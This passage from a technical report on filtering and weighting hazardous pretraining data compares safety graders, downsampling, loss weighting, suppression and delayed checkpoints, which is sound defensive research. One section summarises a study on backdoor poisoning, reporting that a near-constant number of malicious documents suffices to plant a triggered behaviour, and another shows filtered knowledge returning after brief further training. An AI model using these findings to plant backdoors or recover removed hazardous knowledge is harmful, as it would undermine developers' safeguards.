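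Most web text is harmless, so a classifier could score well by nearly always answering 0. To prevent this, the researchers made errors on unsafe examples count for more during training, by a factor of 100 for the larger classifiers. They also prompted a general-purpose model, Qwen 2.5-7B, with the same rubric and took the higher of the two grades. For a document $d$, which the trained classifier handles in chunks $c$, the final grade is

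$$g(d)=\max\Bigl(g_{\text{prompted}}(d),\ \max_{c\in d}\,g_{\text{trained}}(c)\Bigr).$$

The combined grader misses an unsafe document only if both graders miss it, which is why the researchers chose this rule. But the rule also keeps every overestimate that either grader makes. If each grader wrongly gives 10% of harmless documents a 1 or more, and their mistakes are independent, the combined grader does so for 19%. In a corpus of a million documents, 5% of them unsafe, it would flag about 180,000 harmless documents and fewer than 50,000 unsafe ones.

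Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label web pages, with a prompt explaining their classes, and trained a smaller model called HarmFormer on about 253,000 of the labeled pages. HarmFormer assigns a separate label of Safe, Topical or Toxic for each of the five harms.

### How accurate the grades are

Maini and colleagues tested their graders on held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. To measure exact grading, they averaged the F1 scores for the six grades. They also measured recall at cut-offs of grade 1 and grade 3. They compared the graders with two existing filters: Llama Guard, a safety classifier for conversations, and a profanity checker previously used to clean pretraining data.

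| Grader | Exact grade (average F1) | Recall, grade 1 and above | Recall, grade 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| Prompted model | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the two | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard | n/a | 10% | 26% |
| Profanity checker | n/a | 3% | 9% |

The combined grader flags potentially harmful pages well but grades their severity poorly. Its F1 score for exact grades is 0.36, lower than that of the trained classifier alone. This tradeoff suits the researchers, who mainly wanted to keep harmful text out of their safe training set, and they acknowledge that other uses might require better discrimination between levels. A graded scheme is one such use, because it must separate grade 2 from grade 3 as reliably as grade 0 from grade 1, and the combined grader rates a quarter of grade 3 pages too low.

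(The average F1 score is a harsh measure in one respect, because it treats a 4 that should have been a 5 as no better than a 0 that should have been a 5. The comparison with the older filters is also lopsided, since GPT-4o-mini's labels define the right answer and only the new graders learned from those labels or used its rubric.)

Maini and colleagues give no precision figure for the split between safe and unsafe pages, but they describe graders that score too high. Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had graded 0. A page about home-made robotic sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire, got a 4 for suggesting self-harm and possible radiation exposure. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing illegal activity. The combined grader they chose also gives higher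 grades to many pages that should get a 0.

Minder and colleagues later used these grades at a larger scale, scoring about 500 million documents with Maini and colleagues' classifier. They treated everything graded 3 or higher as harmful, which came to 5.5% of the training text. They did not distinguish between a 3 and a 5 when deciding what to filter, so they used the six grades as a binary scale.

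Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 web pages that two specialists labelled independently. The specialists' agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The prompt found Toxic text with 87% precision and 79% recall, for an F1 score of 0.83. HarmFormer scored 0.85, but on a different test set labelled by the prompt itself, so its score measures how well it reproduces the prompt's labels.

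HarmFormer's performance varies widely between harms, which the overall figures don't show. Its F1 score is 0.91 for sexual content but only 0.51 for hate and violence, where it misses more than half of the Toxic pages. Most of the pages it wrongly labels Toxic report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, although the classes are meant to separate reporting from endorsement. The researchers don't score the Topical class separately, so it isn't clear how often their tools would recognise a page that should be kept because it only reports on harm.

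The grades also depend heavily on which model assigns them. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the Toxic pages, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. The researchers had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, which put the other models at a disadvantage, but a developer still can't assume that a published definition will produce the same tiers with a different model.

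### Four documents

Accuracy is of little use if the scale measures the wrong thing. Take four imagined documents:

- a news report of a chemical attack
- an angry rant, full of slurs, against an ethnic group
- a review article that surveys research on a family of viruses
- a calm technical paper on methods for changing a virus's traits

The table shows where each would fall if a careful reader applied the published definitions.

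| Document | WMDP level | Safety score | Mendu class |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Green | 3 or 4 | Topical |
| Rant | Green | 4 or 5 | Toxic |
| Virology review | Yellow | 0 | Safe |
| Methods paper | Yellow or red | 0, or possibly 5 | Safe |

The news report gets a safety score of 3 because it mentions weapons and violence, and detail about the crime could make it a 4. The report is Topical because it doesn't promote the attack. It is probably green on the WMDP levels, but the benchmark's biology questions cover methods used in past attacks, so a detailed enough report might reach yellow. The rant scores near the top on offensiveness, but it contains no technical knowledge and would not help someone make a weapon.

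The methods paper contains no insults, violence or crime and is presented as ordinary research, so a grader going by tone and subject would give it a 0. Grade 5 includes instructions for harmful acts, so a grader who understood what the paper makes possible could justify a 5. But understanding that takes expertise in virology, and the toxic examples added to the classifier's training mix came from forums and abusive comments. The paper would most likely get a 0 and stay in the corpus at full weight. It would also be classed as Safe under Mendu and colleagues' scheme, because weapons research isn't one of their five harms.

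If the methods paper does get a 0, no cut-off can remove it without also removing everything else in the corpus. Removing everything graded 3 or higher would discard the news report and the rant but keep the methods paper. Adding finer grades to the same scale wouldn't help, because the news report and the rant would still rank above the paper despite being less useful to a weapon maker.

Maini and colleagues' scale is meant to stop models producing harmful or toxic text in general, and this isn't a criticism of it for that purpose. Offensiveness and weapons risk are separate properties, so a filter for one may do little about the other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their own filter does little about toxic language.

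The WMDP levels at least rank the two scientific documents above the news report and the rant. They separate the review from the methods paper less reliably, because both are expert-level virology and topic words don't distinguish them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes marking hazardous sentences during training, notes that hazardous and benign knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. The important difference is how much a reader could do with the text, so a scale for weapons risk has to grade that directly.

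Some scales are closer to this purpose, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) grades hazardous science questions on five levels, based on the scale and irreversibility of the possible harm, the intent behind the question, and the subject's status on international control lists. Three large models grade each question, and the majority decides. Human experts step in when the models tie or one refuses to answer.

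Li, Xiong and colleagues also found that even experts have trouble agreeing on a single severity grade. Three doctoral researchers graded model answers to 173 questions, spending almost an hour and a half on each. Their agreement was only 0.57 on overall harmfulness, compared with 0.81 on how usable an answer was and 0.77 on how far it went beyond public knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on harmfulness to experts weighing detail and stakes differently when they have to give a single number, since some answers are detailed but low-stakes and others are high-stakes but vague.

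These were answers from models, and a training document may be harder to judge because no question establishes its purpose. The same separation would still help with the four documents. The news report concerns a terrible event but gives a reader almost nothing to act on, while the methods paper could have both serious consequences and usable detail. Separate grades would record that difference, and the developer could then decide openly how to combine them.

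### Grades as an order

Even a scale that measures the right thing is ordinal, meaning that it only ranks documents. Grade 4 on the safety score is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 0 to 1 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5. Any other increasing set of numbers, such as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, would record the same judgements equally well.

This causes trouble when someone uses the grade in arithmetic. Suppose a developer wants each document's loss weight to fall from 1 at grade 0 to 0 at grade 5. The obvious formula is $w=1-g/5$, where $g$ is the grade. If the developer had labelled the grades with their squares instead, the same approach would give $w=1-g^2/25$.

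| Grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with evenly spaced grades | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Weight with squared grades | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The graders made identical judgements in both rows, yet a document at grade 4 gets almost twice the weight in the second. Nobody meant the choice of labels as a claim about harm, but it changes what the model learns. Averages have the same weakness, because a document graded 0 and one graded 4 have the same average severity as two documents graded 2 only if the grades are evenly spaced.

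Researchers often assume even spacing anyway. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on safety classifiers for Southeast Asia, uses five labels from Safe to Harmful and gives them the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The harmfulness of a text $x$ is then the average of these values $s_c$, weighted by the probability of each label $c$:

$$h(x)=\sum_c s_c\,P(c\mid x).$$

A text scores 0.5 if the classifier assigns it to the middle severity class with certainty, but also if the classifier gives it equal chances of being completely safe or as harmful as the scale allows. The formula therefore mixes severity with the classifier's confidence.

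*SciHazard* similarly scores an answer by multiplying the question's level, one of five, by a factor between 0.25 and 1 that rises with how usable and how new the answer is. A refusal scores zero. The least useful answer to a level 5 question scores 1.25, while the most useful answer to a level 2 question scores 2. If each level stood for ten times as much harm as the one below, the level 5 answer would score higher.

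Some operations are safe with ordinal grades because they depend only on the order of the grades. One is applying a cut-off, since "grade 3 and above" picks out the same documents whatever numbers stand for the grades. Another is taking the higher of two grades, provided both graders use the same scale. Maini and colleagues also avoided treating their grades as quantities when they trained their classifier. It did better when it chose among six classes than when it predicted a number that was rounded to the nearest grade.

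Coarse grades can still cause difficulties at a cut-off. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces unsafe behaviour in models to their training data, includes a comparison method that uses the same rubric to decide which documents to remove. With only six grades for a whole corpus, large groups of documents will share a grade, and the scale does not rank documents within a group. When the cut-off falls inside a group, the method picks at random which of its documents to keep.

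Ordinal grades can therefore validly define tiers, but the weight for each tier has to come from another source, such as a measurement of how much a model learns from documents at that weight.

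## Downsampling documents and lowering their training weight

Downsampling a tier can lead a model to learn different facts than lowering the tier's loss weight would, although the two methods look almost identical in theory. The effect of either method on dangerous knowledge depends on how many times a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. Researchers have mostly measured this with harmless, invented facts.

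### The same average by two routes

Suppose a developer keeps each document $d$ of a tier $T$ with probability $q$ and drops it otherwise. Let $B_d$ be 1 for a document that stays and 0 for one that goes. Each training step moves the model's parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell(d,\theta)$. The tier's average contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{d\in T}B_d\,\nabla\ell(d,\theta)\Bigr]=q\sum_{d\in T}\nabla\ell(d,\theta).$$

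A developer who keeps every document and multiplies its loss by $w$ gets a contribution of $w\sum_{d\in T}\nabla\ell(d,\theta)$. When $q=w$, the two are equal.

Downsampling and downweighting are equal only on average. If both are set to 0.1, a downsampled document has a one-in-ten chance of being included at full weight, while a downweighted document is always included at a tenth of full weight. When thousands of documents repeat the same material, the randomness averages out and the difference hardly matters. When only a few documents state a fact, downsampling may remove it from training entirely.

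A document with a lowered training weight takes as much computation as any other, even though the developer scales away most of its effect. Downsampling frees that computation for harmless text.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the model, can also separate the two methods. Developers often train language models with an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and (leaving out some details) it changes the parameter by

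$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Multiply every gradient by 0.1, and both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink to a tenth, so the update stays practically the same. When the weight applies to only one tier, the result depends on what else moves the parameter. If the whole corpus moves it, $v$ mostly reflects the other documents, and the weight works as intended. But if a parameter responds to little besides the tier, the optimiser cancels much of the weight. Specialised facts may well depend on parameters like that. Downsampling is less exposed to this problem, because it makes the pushes rarer rather than weaker.

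So a weight of 0.1 doesn't guarantee a tenth of the learning, and a developer would have to measure what it does.

### What a 10% keep rate does to a fact

Suppose a developer keeps each document in a tier with an independent probability of 10%. A fact stated in 400 of the documents will remain in 40 on average, and usually in between 28 and 52. A fact stated in 8 documents will remain in 0.8 on average, and the probability that none of the 8 are kept is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

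| Documents that state the fact | Average number kept | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 22 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 44 | 4.4 | 1% |
| 400 | 40 | practically zero |

If each document is kept with probability 0.1, then out of 1,000 facts with 8 documents each, about 430 would disappear, 383 would keep a single document and 187 would keep two or more. With a loss weight of 0.1 instead, none would disappear, because the model would still train on all eight documents for each fact.

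Repeated passes widen the gap. If training goes through the corpus four times, the 8 documents provide 32 exposures. A developer who draws the sample once, before training, still has a 43% chance of losing the fact, and any document that survives appears four times. A developer who draws a new sample for each pass has only about a 3% chance of losing the fact, because all 32 exposures would have to drop out. The average is 3.2 exposures either way, so a developer who wants to remove rare facts should draw the sample once.

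Downsampling therefore tends to remove facts that appear in few documents and keep facts that appear in many, whether they are useful or hazardous. This helps if a tier's hazardous facts are obscure and its useful facts are common, which is plausible for some subjects. But a tier of specialist virology will also contain many obscure facts that are useful and not hazardous.

If 20 ordinary textbooks outside the tier repeat a useful fact, the model would still learn it even if the developer deleted the whole tier. Compared with deletion, a 10% keep rate mainly preserves facts that appear often inside the tier and seldom outside it. That is worthwhile if those facts are mostly mainstream science that the classifier incidentally flagged, but not if they are mostly what made the tier hazardous.

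### How many exposures a model needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people to measure how much a model can store. They generated up to 20 million biographies with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details, totaling about 48 bits of information per person. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters only on these biographies. They then used how well a model predicted the names and details to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

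The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. (Later work that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises puts the maximum nearer 3.6 bits.) Cutting exposures by 90% therefore only halved what these models could store. A model with spare capacity might lose even less. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, and a hazardous tier is tiny by comparison.

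But documents in a hazardous tier compete with the rest of the corpus for the model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful biographies, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Both figures are relative to a model trained on the facts 100 times with no junk. So cutting exposures to a tenth reduced storage by a factor of about 15 with junk, compared with 2 without it. Downsampling may be much more effective in a real corpus than the results without junk suggest.

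Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model that repeatedly sees a fact in a single wording can memorise the sentence yet be almost unable to use the fact to answer questions, and that varying the wording fixes this. If eight documents each word a fact differently and downsampling removes seven, the model sees only one phrasing, however many times it reads it, whereas lowering the documents' loss weight keeps all eight. Downsampling may therefore leave the model with less usable knowledge than weighting at the same average influence, although these experiments did not compare the two methods directly.

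### Thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied the competition between facts and other text more directly. They mixed synthetic biographies into web text and varied the biographies' share. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing at shares of 25% or less and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero at a 30% share and jumped to about 80% at a 40% share.

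Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times, three times the exposure at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached their storage capacity. The number of exposures evidently isn't enough to predict what a model learns, because a fact's frequency relative to the rest of the data also matters.

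Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and a well-trained one uses it wherever it reduces the loss most. Let $r$ be the share of the corpus that states the facts, $p$ the frequency of one fact within that share, and $F(M)$ the lowest loss on the web text that a model of capacity $M$ can reach. Storing the facts becomes worthwhile when

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,p>-F'(M).$$

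The right-hand side is how much the web-text loss would fall with one more unit of capacity. When the facts are too rare, using capacity for the web text always reduces the total loss more than using it for the facts. A loss weight $w$ on the facts would multiply the left-hand side, so in this theory a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as making each fact about ten times rarer.

This makes the difference between the two methods much larger. Suppose 1,000 facts each appear in a single document that the model reads many times. Keeping 10% of the documents removes about 900 of the facts and leaves 100 roughly as frequent as before, so the model still learns those if it would have learned them from the full dataset. A weight of 0.1 makes all 1,000 facts less worth storing. The model may then learn none of them or, if they are still above the threshold for storage, all of them. A developer who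 wants a predictable reduction would prefer downsampling, while one who is confident that the lower weight puts the facts below the threshold would prefer downweighting.

Downsampling can backfire if the developer repeats the remaining documents to restore the tier's share of the corpus. To help models learn more, Gu and colleagues randomly discarded some biographies and repeated the rest to keep the share constant. A 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost nothing from the full set scored 23.5% with a quarter of the biographies and 39.8% with just over half, because the remaining facts had become frequent enough for the model to learn. A developer who downsamples hazardous biology and then restores biology's share of the corpus should therefore add harmless biology rather than repeat the remaining hazardous documents.

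Larger models also learn rarer facts. In a further experiment with synthetic biographies, Gu and colleagues found that the threshold frequency fell roughly as $M^{-1.15}$, where $M$ is the number of parameters. On that trend, a model about seven times larger could learn a fact ten times rarer, which would offset a 10% keep rate. They also found that larger models in three open-weight families could recall less popular facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a proxy for frequency. So if a keep rate prevents a small model from learning something, a developer can't assume it will do the same for a large one.

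These thresholds probably won't be as sharp in a tier of hazardous documents. Synthetic biographies are uniform, so they all cross the threshold together. Real documents mix facts of different frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues expect the jump to blur in such data, even though each fact still has its own threshold. They also saw similar jumps in a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points. It is unclear whether the same holds for the interconnected, partly practical knowledge that worries biosecurity experts.

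### Percentages and counts

The number of documents left after downsampling may matter more than the percentage kept. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who add malicious documents to a training corpus to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the corpus. The researchers trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of documents the attack needed stayed nearly constant.

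This seems to conflict with the finding that frequency matters, but the two fit together quite well. Developers usually give larger models proportionally more text, as Souly and colleagues did. If the threshold frequency falls as $M^{-1.15}$ while the corpus grows roughly as $M$, the number of exposures at the threshold is proportional to

$$M^{-1.15}\times M=M^{-0.15}.$$

That number falls by only about a third when model size increases twentyfold. This rough calculation combines a law for facts with an experiment on backdoors, but it suggests that both results could reflect larger models learning from rarer text.

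If the mix of documents stays the same, downsampling at a fixed keep rate leaves more hazardous documents as the corpus grows. In a corpus ten times larger, a 10% keep rate leaves as many hazardous documents as the old corpus contained before any downsampling. To leave only as many as a 10% rate left in the old corpus, the developer would have to cut the rate to 1%.

The number of poisoned documents doesn't carry over to hazardous knowledge, because an attacker designs those documents to teach one simple response to one trigger. Hazardous science is spread over papers that were written for other purposes, and a model may need many of them to learn anything dangerous. The experiment makes it hard to assume that a few hundred documents are harmless just because they are a tiny share of a corpus, but a developer can't use it to work out how many virology papers are too many.

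### Weighting, filtering and tagging on the same scores

Few experiments compare different ways of handling the same scored text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early one, which used models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The unwanted text was toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks a style guide. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code a reward $R$, lower for worse text, and the researchers trained models with five methods that used the rewards differently.

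| Method | Treatment of badly scored text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents with a low average reward | Best or second best at reducing unwanted output, but the largest loss of ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Keep the text and mark it with a control token | Best overall balance |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make the text less probable | Large reduction in toxicity, slight reductions elsewhere |
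| Reward-weighted regression | Keep the text at a lower loss weight | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, after comparing the reward with what the model expected | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

Loss weighting did badly. Reward-weighted regression gives each passage the weight

$$w=e^{R/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how steeply the weight falls. For toxicity, $R$ ran from 0 for text that was certainly harmless to −1 for text that was certainly toxic. With $\beta=1$, the worst text would keep 37% of its weight. With $\beta=0.1$ it would keep less than a hundredth of 1%, and the method would amount to deletion. The same formula can therefore produce anything from a gentle downweighting to a filter, which limits what can be concluded about weighting in general from one comparison.

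There are other reasons for caution. The toxicity reward was based on a classifier's confidence, so a sentence lost weight for being recognisably toxic, regardless of how severe the toxicity was. Filtering removed whole documents while weighting applied to sentences or lines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting text instead of removing it. Korbak and colleagues measured how often the models produced unwanted text, because they wanted a model to learn from such text without imitating it. Conditional training did best by that measure, cutting the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. A developer who wants a model to lack knowledge has the opposite aim, and would consider it a failure if the model learned from the text but didn't repeat it.

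Loss weights are also used to improve the quality of training. *ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorted text by topic and adjusted each topic's weight between 0.1 and 5 during training. It first gave more weight to topics that the model found hard to predict, then lowered the weight of topics that stayed hard, on the theory that these contained more noise. The 124-million-parameter model predicted most held-out text better than one trained normally. On language tests, it was better at judging grammar but worse at some other tasks. The experiment shows that graded weights are practical to run, but it didn't test what the model still knew about a topic whose weight had dropped to 0.1, which anyone designing a hazard scheme would need to know.

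In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three robot-control models on 5,000 human demonstrations of uneven quality, in which some operators hesitated or took detours. They scored the demonstrations, then either weighted them by score, filtered out the worse half, or kept them all with a quality tag from 1 to 5. For one model, tagging and weighting worked about equally well and both beat filtering. For another, tagging worked best, and for the third, filtering and weighting both beat tagging.

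The results also varied widely between runs of the same experiment. In one model, tagging improved the success rate by an average of 23% over three runs, but the standard deviation was 45 percentage points. Yan and colleagues studied robot gripper control, which is very different from recalling virology, and their labels measure quality rather than danger. Even so, the instability is a reason not to choose between weighting and filtering based on a single training run. The study also compared each filter with randomly removing half the data, and in one setting random removal did better. Hazard studies could use the same control.

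### A moderate dose of bad text

One argument for keeping some unwanted text comes from work on toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal representation of it was less entangled with other features. They initially wrote more toxic text, but standard methods for reducing toxicity after pretraining worked better on them. With too much toxic text, the models could become harder to steer again.

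If the best amount of toxic text lies somewhere between none and all of it, downsampling is the natural way to reach that amount. This is probably the clearest case for a middle tier of text that is useful *because* it is toxic, and such a tier suits a scale of offensiveness like the one Maini and colleagues use.

But toxicity is a behavior that later training can discourage, whereas refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford also found with their token-filtered models that a model does not necessarily need that knowledge in order to refuse. Including a moderate amount of weapons research in the training data would therefore need some other justification, such as the legitimate science in the same documents.

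### Weights below zero

A negative weight goes further than removal by training the model to be worse at predicting a document. Korbak and colleagues found that unlikelihood training, a related method, gave inconsistent results. Of the methods they tested, it resisted hostile prompts best on toxicity and worst on personal information.

In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi remove the most medical 20% of the corpus and also train against the most medical 5%. They take one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

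Glarou and Jaggi use two cut-offs because wrongly removing a harmless document only deprives the model of it, whereas wrongly suppressing one trains the model against useful knowledge. They therefore set the stricter cut-off, used for suppression, for precision. Of the labelled documents above it, 94% were medical, though it caught only about half of all the medical ones. The same reasoning would apply to any graded scheme, since a developer should be surer that a document belongs in a tier when the response is harsher.

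The researchers compared four models of about a billion parameters with an unfiltered one. They measured what each model had lost by its loss on test questions, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers. They then trained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of training it needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

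| Method | Added loss, biology questions | Added loss, medical questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, catching up took about 20 times as much medical text as with document filtering alone, and the extra loss on biology was fairly small. The tradeoff was worse at 113 million parameters, where catching up took only three times as much text and the added loss on biology was 1.01 with suppression, compared with 0.49 without it. Glarou and Jaggi see the improvement with size as a favourable trend, but they used gentler suppression in the largest model and pretrained only one model for each setting.

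The absolute amounts are also small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, so recovery takes very little training with suppression and almost none without it. The amounts may be small partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style. After longer training on medical text, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but about as well as the token-filtered one.

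How the optimiser handles suppression matters a great deal. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate running averages for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. When the two shared one set, which is closer to simply putting a negative weight in the training loss, biology suffered far more. In one small model, the added loss on biology papers rose from 0.57 to 25.6, with almost no change in general loss. Medical loss rose sharply too, but nearly all of the extra vanished within the first few steps of further training. A developer who simply made $w(d)$ negative could therefore do serious damage to neighbouring science and get no lasting protection in return. Separate averages avoid most of this but need a third to a half more memory. The suppression steps themselves add only about 2% to the computation.

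### The missing comparison

DETER comes closest to testing graded against binary responses, because Glarou and Jaggi compare a filter with one cut-off to the same filter with a second, harsher tier added. But their tiers don't grade hazard, and they ran the plain document filter at only one setting. A stricter setting might have closed some of the gap between the two filters. The added tier is also harsher than removal, so the result is not evidence about a tier milder than removal, where most dual-use science would go.

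None of these experiments compares a graded response with a binary one on the same hazard labels, and neither do the filtering studies by O'Brien, Chen, Rathi and their colleagues. A direct test would use one set of severity labels and train models on several versions of the corpus. Some versions would delete everything above a cut-off, with a different cut-off in each. Others would delete only the top tier and downsample or downweight the next one. The developer would then compare models that had lost the same amount of proxy knowledge to see which had kept more of the nearby science, such as benign virology. The test would need several model sizes to be conclusive, since a keep rate that stops a small model from learning a fact may not stop one seven times larger.

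## Introducing hazardous documents late, or confining them to removable parameters

Lowering the keep rate or loss weight of hazardous documents produces a single model, so a virologist and an attacker get the same partial knowledge. A developer can also get two models from one training run, a public model without knowledge from the hazardous tier and a full model for trusted users only. To do this, the developer can save a copy of the model late in pretraining and then introduce the tier, or let the tier change only a small set of parameters and remove them for most users.

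### Stages and checkpoints

Many developers now pretrain in stages. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then raised the learning rate again for an annealing stage of 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing text was fresh web pages, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and instructions with answers. They included a lot of science partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on the proxy questions. Developers use annealing for the text they most want a model to learn, so it seems an odd stage at which to introduce a hazardous tier.

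Delaying the tier can still reduce exposures if training repeats the corpus. If training goes through the corpus four times and includes the tier only in the last pass, the model trains on each hazardous document once instead of four times. For models trained on their corpus only about once, as O'Brien's were, delay doesn't reduce exposures and only puts the hazardous documents closer together. A tier that makes up 1% of a corpus makes up 10% of the text in the last tenth of training if the developer confines it there. Gu and colleagues found that a model may fail to learn facts that are too rare relative to the rest of its data, so this concentration could make the model learn more from the tier. To reduce exposures in a single pass, the developer also has to discard some of the documents.

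The better reason to introduce a hazardous tier late is that the developer can first save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters. That checkpoint has not been trained on the tier, so releasing it to the public has the same result as binary exclusion. If the tier is introduced during annealing, though, the checkpoint also lacks training on the useful annealing data, and the developer would have to anneal it twice, once with the tier and once without. With O'Brien's proportions, the second annealing would add about 9% to the training compute, whereas training a second model from scratch would add 100%.

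### Whether late text leaves a stronger mark

Introducing hazardous documents late may cause a model to learn them especially well. Later training can overwrite what a model learned early, but no further pretraining follows the hazardous tier to overwrite it. However, the learning rate is falling by then, so each document changes the parameters less. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

O'Brien and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They varied the filter by training stage, trying each combination of the keyword list alone and the keyword list followed by a classifier. The strict and looser filters described earlier are the second and third rows here.

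| Main-stage filter | Annealing filter | Proxy questions, average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0% | 43.2% |

Adding the classifier during annealing raised the MMLU score by 0.7 or 1.6 points, depending on the main-stage filter, while adding it during the main stage didn't raise the score. This suggests that a developer who can filter carefully in only one stage should do so during annealing, where science is concentrated. The four filtered models differ by about one point on the proxy questions. With around a thousand questions per test and one model per setting, that difference is too small to interpret.

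These models can't show the effect of delaying hazardous documents, because every filtered model had a filter in both stages. A useful experiment would compare a model filtered only in the main stage with one filtered only during annealing.

More direct evidence comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They used two million machine-written children's stories in 48 categories and treated four as if they were hazardous. They trained some small models, with 26 million parameters, on data that had one of these four categories mixed in throughout. They trained others on the 44 ordinary categories first and added one of the four only in a later phase, with one batch of it for every two ordinary batches.

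The researchers measure the result as a compute ratio, roughly the inverse of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford calculated. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts these stories as well as an unfiltered baseline did 60% of the way through its training.

Models trained on a category late reached a ratio of 1.03 on it, compared with 0.96 for those trained on it throughout, so late training on the category was slightly more effective. The late-trained models did worse on ordinary stories (0.87 against 0.96), but they also had less ordinary training because the researchers divided the budget of one run among all the branches.

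Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800-million-parameter models and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In the late phase, one batch in five came from the added subject, and the learning rate was a fifth of the original. The results were again close to those of models that had seen the subject throughout. They conclude that the order of the data made little difference in their setting, but warn that it might matter more with a larger share of specialist text or repeated passes.

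Other evidence points the other way. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites work suggesting that adding text after pretraining may be less effective than including it from the start. O'Brien's filtered models also still trailed the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of further training on proxy papers, though the comparison is uneven because the unfiltered model had seen far more text of the kind the filter removes.

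Roland and colleagues cite a finding that a model can lose earlier abilities when developers introduce a new subject late in training, and they kept ordinary text in the late phase to limit this. A developer who trains the full model on only the hazardous tier at the end could therefore give trusted scientists a worse general assistant.

On this evidence, delay is a poor way to make the full model know less. Its value lies in the checkpoint saved beforehand.

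### Timing and behaviour

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies timing directly, but it mostly measures behaviour. The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added cautionary rewrites and examples of refusal, both made from harmful documents, to the safe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, with warning tags in some versions. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone.

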